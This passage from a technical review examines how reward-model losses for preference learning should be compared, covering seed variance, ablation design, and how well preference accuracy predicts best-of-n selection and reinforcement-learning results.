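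Accuracy figures alone don't show how many pairs the two models disagree on. If each model is right on about 80% of roughly 1,000 pairs and we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is 1.8 points. When both models are tested on the same pairs, reporting the number of disagreements would allow a much more precise comparison.

Noisy test labels can also hide a real difference. If a quarter of the labels were reversed at random, a true gap of 4 points would shrink to 2 on average. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that training on unanimous labels raised the separate scorer's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but accuracy stayed at 59.0% when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair.

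### Chance in training

The standard error above applies to two finished models. Repeating the training with another random seed, which typically changes the order of the data and the starting values of new layers, produces different models. A larger test set cannot remove this variation, which adds to the sampling error. The variation matters because a claim about a loss should hold beyond one training run.

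*ActiveUltraFeedback* measured how much scores vary between seeds for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss from an 8-billion-parameter model. Across five seeds, the average score on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Individual categories varied more, with standard deviations from 1.9 points for factuality to 7.2 for pairs designed to test ties. If two losses each have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the gap between a single run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A gap would have to exceed 3 points to be clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

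Fixing the seed can make a result repeatable without making it representative. When the team trained five times with seed 42, the average score varied by only 0.4 points, but the safety score with that seed was 9.3 points higher than the average over the five different seeds.

Other kinds of training can vary even more. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Greek-language reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. This range of 7.7 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they had measured. They give a standard formula for the number of seeds needed per method:

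n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · s / Δ)²

Here, s is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the true difference. With this many seeds, a test at the 5% significance level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If s is 1.1, as for the reward models above, a 2-point difference takes 7 seeds per loss to detect, and a 1-point difference takes 26. Most of the differences between pairwise losses in the Skywork-Reward ablation were smaller than 1 point.

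The variation between seeds may also depend on the loss. *CaveBench* (2026) trained language models directly on preferences, with two seeds per method. Both runs with SimPO, which uses pairs, scored 57.2%. The runs with KTO, which uses good/bad labels, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. Two runs per method are too few to establish that KTO is less stable, but the results are a reason to repeat runs of both methods in a comparison, not only the new one.

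Using the same seeds for both methods can make a comparison more precise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared GAPO, its method for training language models, with SimPO on three new seeds. GAPO scored higher by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, an average gain of 3.07 with a standard error of 0.39. The paper separately reported the result for the seed used during development, so choices that happened to suit that seed could not inflate the average.

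### An adequate ablation

A convincing ablation of a batch-wise loss would use the same preference pairs, base model, architecture and number of responses processed in training for every loss. Each loss would get its own search over learning rates and batch sizes, with an equal budget and a separate set of validation pairs. The researchers would then retrain the chosen versions with several new seeds and report how often the models disagree on the test pairs.

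These steps would show whether the batch-wise loss helps, but not whether the inferred comparisons are correct. That requires a control in which annotators judge the same cross-prompt comparisons that the loss would otherwise guess:

| Training version | Comparisons added to the original pairs | Source of the added labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise | None | None |
| Inferred | Responses to different prompts | Assumed from the original labels |
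| Judged | The same comparisons as in the inferred version | Annotators |
| More pairs | The same number of new same-prompt pairs | Annotators |

If the inferred version is more accurate than the plain one, developers can gain accuracy without collecting more labels. The gap between the inferred and judged versions shows how much accuracy is lost to false guesses. Comparing the judged version with the one that has more pairs shows whether cross-prompt judgements improve accuracy more than ordinary ones. Without this last version, any gain from the judged comparisons could come from having more human labels.

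Annotators could not judge all 4,032 inferred comparisons in every batch of 64 pairs. Researchers could instead sample one inferred comparison for each original pair. A dataset of 40,000 pairs would then need 40,000 cross-prompt judgements and 40,000 new same-prompt judgements. A simulated annotator, such as the one Sun and colleagues used, could supply them more cheaply, but they would be less realistic.

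Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Sun and colleagues compared same-prompt judgements with cross-prompt ones, but did not test inferred labels. Bertram and colleagues removed inferred comparisons from their card-choice model, but did not replace them with judged ones. No one has yet measured how much wrong inferred comparisons harm text reward models.

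## Whether higher preference accuracy gives a better training signal

Developers use reward models to choose among responses and to train language models, but a loss that raises preference accuracy may not improve the results of either use. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called this problem "objective mismatch". Reward model training, reinforcement learning and the final evaluation each have a different target, so progress at one stage need not carry over to the next. The term comes from earlier work on model-based reinforcement learning, where a more accurate model of the environment does not always lead to better control. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and does not test any losses.

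### Best-of-n selection and per-prompt baselines

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With the two prompts from the first section and n = 2, the developer keeps the response to A with a reward of 2.0 and the response to B with a reward of 0.5. Best-of-n selection never compares a response to A with a response to B.

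Reinforcement learning uses the size of the rewards as well as their order. Each update makes a response more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. Many methods use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt:

advantage = reward − mean reward for that prompt

The means are 1.5 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B. Subtracting each prompt's mean leaves +0.5 and −0.5 for both, so the offset between the prompts disappears.

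A common scale across prompts therefore cannot by itself improve either use. A batch-wise loss could still help if its extra comparisons made the network better at ordering responses to the same prompt, as labelled cross-prompt comparisons did for Sun and colleagues.

An offset between prompts can still matter when developers combine several rewards. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators on a preference reward plus checks that the image follows the prompt. It rescales each reward by its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, adds the rewards, then subtracts each prompt's average. In the two-prompt example, the offset raises the preference reward's standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.90. The 1-point gap within each pair therefore becomes 1.11 instead of 2.0 after rescaling, which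 almost halves the preference reward's weight relative to the others.

### Uses that need a common scale

Other uses compare scores across prompts directly. The table shows what happens if we add 10 to both of B's scores.

| Use | Original scores | After adding 10 to B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best response to each prompt | One from A, one from B | No change |
| Reinforcement learning with a per-prompt baseline | +0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt | No change |
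| Keep the top half of all four responses | Both from A | Both from B |
| Accept every response above 0.75 | Both from A | All four |

The third use is common in data filtering. *Poolwise* (2026) evaluates reward models on it by pooling responses to many prompts, keeping the 30% with the highest scores, and measuring their average quality. It also calculates the most that a better common scale could raise this average by changing how many responses each prompt contributes, with the order within each prompt unchanged.

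A batch-wise loss might not produce that gain, because on ordinary preference pairs it pulls prompts' scores together whether or not their responses are equally good. In the example, the top-half filter would then keep the preferred response to each prompt, even if A's rejected response were better than B's preferred one. A developer with several responses per prompt could get the same even spread across prompts by subtracting each prompt's mean score from the scores of its responses. The batch-wise loss has a clearer advantage when each prompt has only one response, or when the labels are comparable across prompts.

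Fixed thresholds have the same problem. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) studies when to stop generating responses, and reports that typical rewards differ so much across 100 prompts that one threshold is inadequate. It instead sets a target κ at a chosen percentile of the rewards for each prompt. A response with reward v then gets an acceptance rate of

min(2σ(v − κ), 1)

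This equals 1 at the target and 0.54 one point below it. Any offset cancels because it raises v and κ equally, but the developer must estimate the percentile separately for each prompt.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) treats responses that score above zero as acceptable. Even if zero is a meaningful cutoff for a single response, the threshold has to rise with the number of responses. Suppose no response to a hard prompt is acceptable, but 10% score above zero by mistake. If the errors are independent, the best of 16 responses will pass 81% of the time. Lowering that rate to 10% requires a threshold near the 99.3rd percentile of scores on hard prompts. A batch-wise loss would not determine which responses score above zero, so the developer would still have to set the cutoff with labelled examples.

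### Accuracy and best-of-n results

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection. For imperfect models, the outcome depends on which responses they misjudge, because a model can rank most pairs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad response.

*RewardBench 2* is closer to this use than pairwise tests are, because the correct response must beat three others. A model that ranked each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 51% of these questions right. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users.

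One domain, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 5 for red, 2 for blue and 1 for brown meet the first condition but fail the second. Ties therefore depends on the size of the score differences as well as the order of the scores. But it only compares answers to the same question, so it does not test whether scores are comparable across prompts.

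*RewardBench 2* tested whether benchmark scores predict best-of-n results by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-n results. This is strong evidence that accuracy is useful for comparing very different reward models, but much weaker evidence that it is useful for comparing two losses whose accuracies differ by a point.

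The link is weaker when the accuracy test measures something other than the final goal. Su and colleagues used eight reward models to choose the best of 50 images for each prompt, then judged the choices with GenEval, which checks whether an image has the requested objects, colours, positions and counts. All figures are percentages. SD-Turbo and FLUX.1-Schnell are image generators, and the last row shows the model trained with CrossPairs, which pair one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt.

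| Reward model | Preference accuracy | GenEval, SD-Turbo | GenEval, FLUX.1-Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 56.8 | 61.1 | 75.3 |
| CLIP | 57.1 | 57.3 | 75.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 60.0 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 60.0 | 71.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.2 | 74.9 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 57.9 | 71.8 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 75.5 |
| With CrossPairs | 66.3 | 64.5 | 78.1 |

The correlation between preference accuracy and GenEval is about 0.4 for SD-Turbo and close to zero for FLUX.1-Schnell, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate. With FLUX.1-Schnell, CLIP, which matches images to text and has no preference training, came second on GenEval despite having almost the lowest preference accuracy. Human preferences also reflect beauty and style, which GenEval does not test.

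The CrossPairs model did best with both generators, but the other seven models differ from it in size, data and design. The fairer comparison is with the version trained without CrossPairs, which has the same preference accuracy. That version did only slightly worse in best-of-n selection, and not for every combination of generator and n.

### Accuracy and reinforcement learning

The same two reward models had very different effects in reinforcement learning. When Su and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the version without CrossPairs, its GenEval score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to 39% after 50. With the CrossPairs version, it reached 61.5%. Best-of-n selection only picks from images the generator already produces, but reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so a small bias in the reward can build up over many updates.

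For language models, too, *RewardBench 2* scores predict reinforcement learning results less well than best-of-n results. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models. All the reasonably good ones raised its average on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60, although their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the language model, or was trained on a different set of prompts, even if its accuracy was high.

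Other work also finds that accuracy is an incomplete guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that a higher RewardBench score did not reliably lead to better answers after reinforcement learning. It also reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the language model's outputs longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one did not. *R-Align* (2026) finds that, for reward models that write out their judgement, accuracy only weakly predicts results after reinforcement learning, and that a measure that also checks their reasoning predicts them much better.

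Razin and colleagues offer one explanation. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, but reinforcement learning needs differences to learn from. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards for a prompt when the language model itself writes the responses. An offset for the prompt does not affect it. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

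(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Suppose a language model gives A's two responses equally often. With rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the variance is 0.25. If the rewards were 1.51 and 1.50, the order and the accuracy would be the same, but the variance would be 10,000 times smaller and the minimum training time about 22 times longer. A developer could undo the effect of shrinking all rewards uniformly by multiplying them by 100, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't fix a reward model that separates unusual responses well but scores the likely ones almost alike.

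To test this, they trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss and varied the share of training pairs that came from the language model they would later train. The rest came from UltraFeedback. They again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They also made a sixth, perfectly accurate reward model by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
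|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the benefits of such a model level off sooner and can reverse. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy.

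These correlations make accuracy look less useful than it is. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses fall together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The clearest evidence for variance comes from the squeezed model, which the team deliberately built to have low variance. The choice of test pairs also matters. In the table, the trained model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the responses it would have to score.

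Some reward errors may even help training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, simulate a case in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, the model settles on it for a long time. Scoring it −1 instead, which a benchmark would count as an error, lets the model move straight to the best response.

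They also trained each of four language models with 13 existing reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They then tried not counting a misranked pair as an error if the rejected response scored below the average for the language model's responses, since training would not favour it anyway. This modified accuracy usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation was still below 0.4.

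### More preference data for the reward model

Ban and colleagues directly measured how preference data affects the trained model. They took four checkpoints from the training of one reward model and used each to train the image generator FLUX.2-dev with the same recipe. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to compare the resulting images with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts.

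| Preference pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate against the original generator |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The win rate rises substantially from 10,000 to 5.6 million pairs. The middle two win rates are effectively equal, because each has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points. Each figure comes from one training run and is the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same prompts. The generator's rating also rose from 1,133 to 1,190 in blind votes by people on a public leaderboard.

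With the full 5.6 million pairs, the preference reward alone gave a win rate of only 50.7%. The preference score kept rising during training while image quality levelled off and then fell. Adding checks on whether the image followed the prompt produced most of the improvement.

### Experiments that changed the loss

*RewardBench 2* trained all of its own reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, and so did Razin, Su and Ban and their colleagues. The teams varied the data, and *RewardBench 2* also varied the starting model and training settings. Public reward models in the larger comparisons may have used other losses, but they differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the loss.

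Sun and colleagues varied the loss and measured best-of-500 results, where classification usually beat Bradley-Terry on noisy labels. They chose this test partly because running reinforcement learning for 12,000 set-ups would have taken too much computation. They also argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the true order, since any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the best response unchanged. That holds for best-of-n selection, but squeezing ArmoRM's scores is such a transformation, and it slowed reinforcement learning. A loss that does better at best-of-n selection could therefore still give a worse training signal.

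A loss can also change score differences without changing accuracy, as the margin in *MathTutorBench* did. Rescaling the rewards removes this effect if all the differences grow by the same factor, but reinforcement learning could turn out differently if they grow more for some kinds of response than for others. In the closest test of this for text, Hong and colleagues' penalty barely changed accuracy but led to much shorter answers, though it added no comparisons between prompts.
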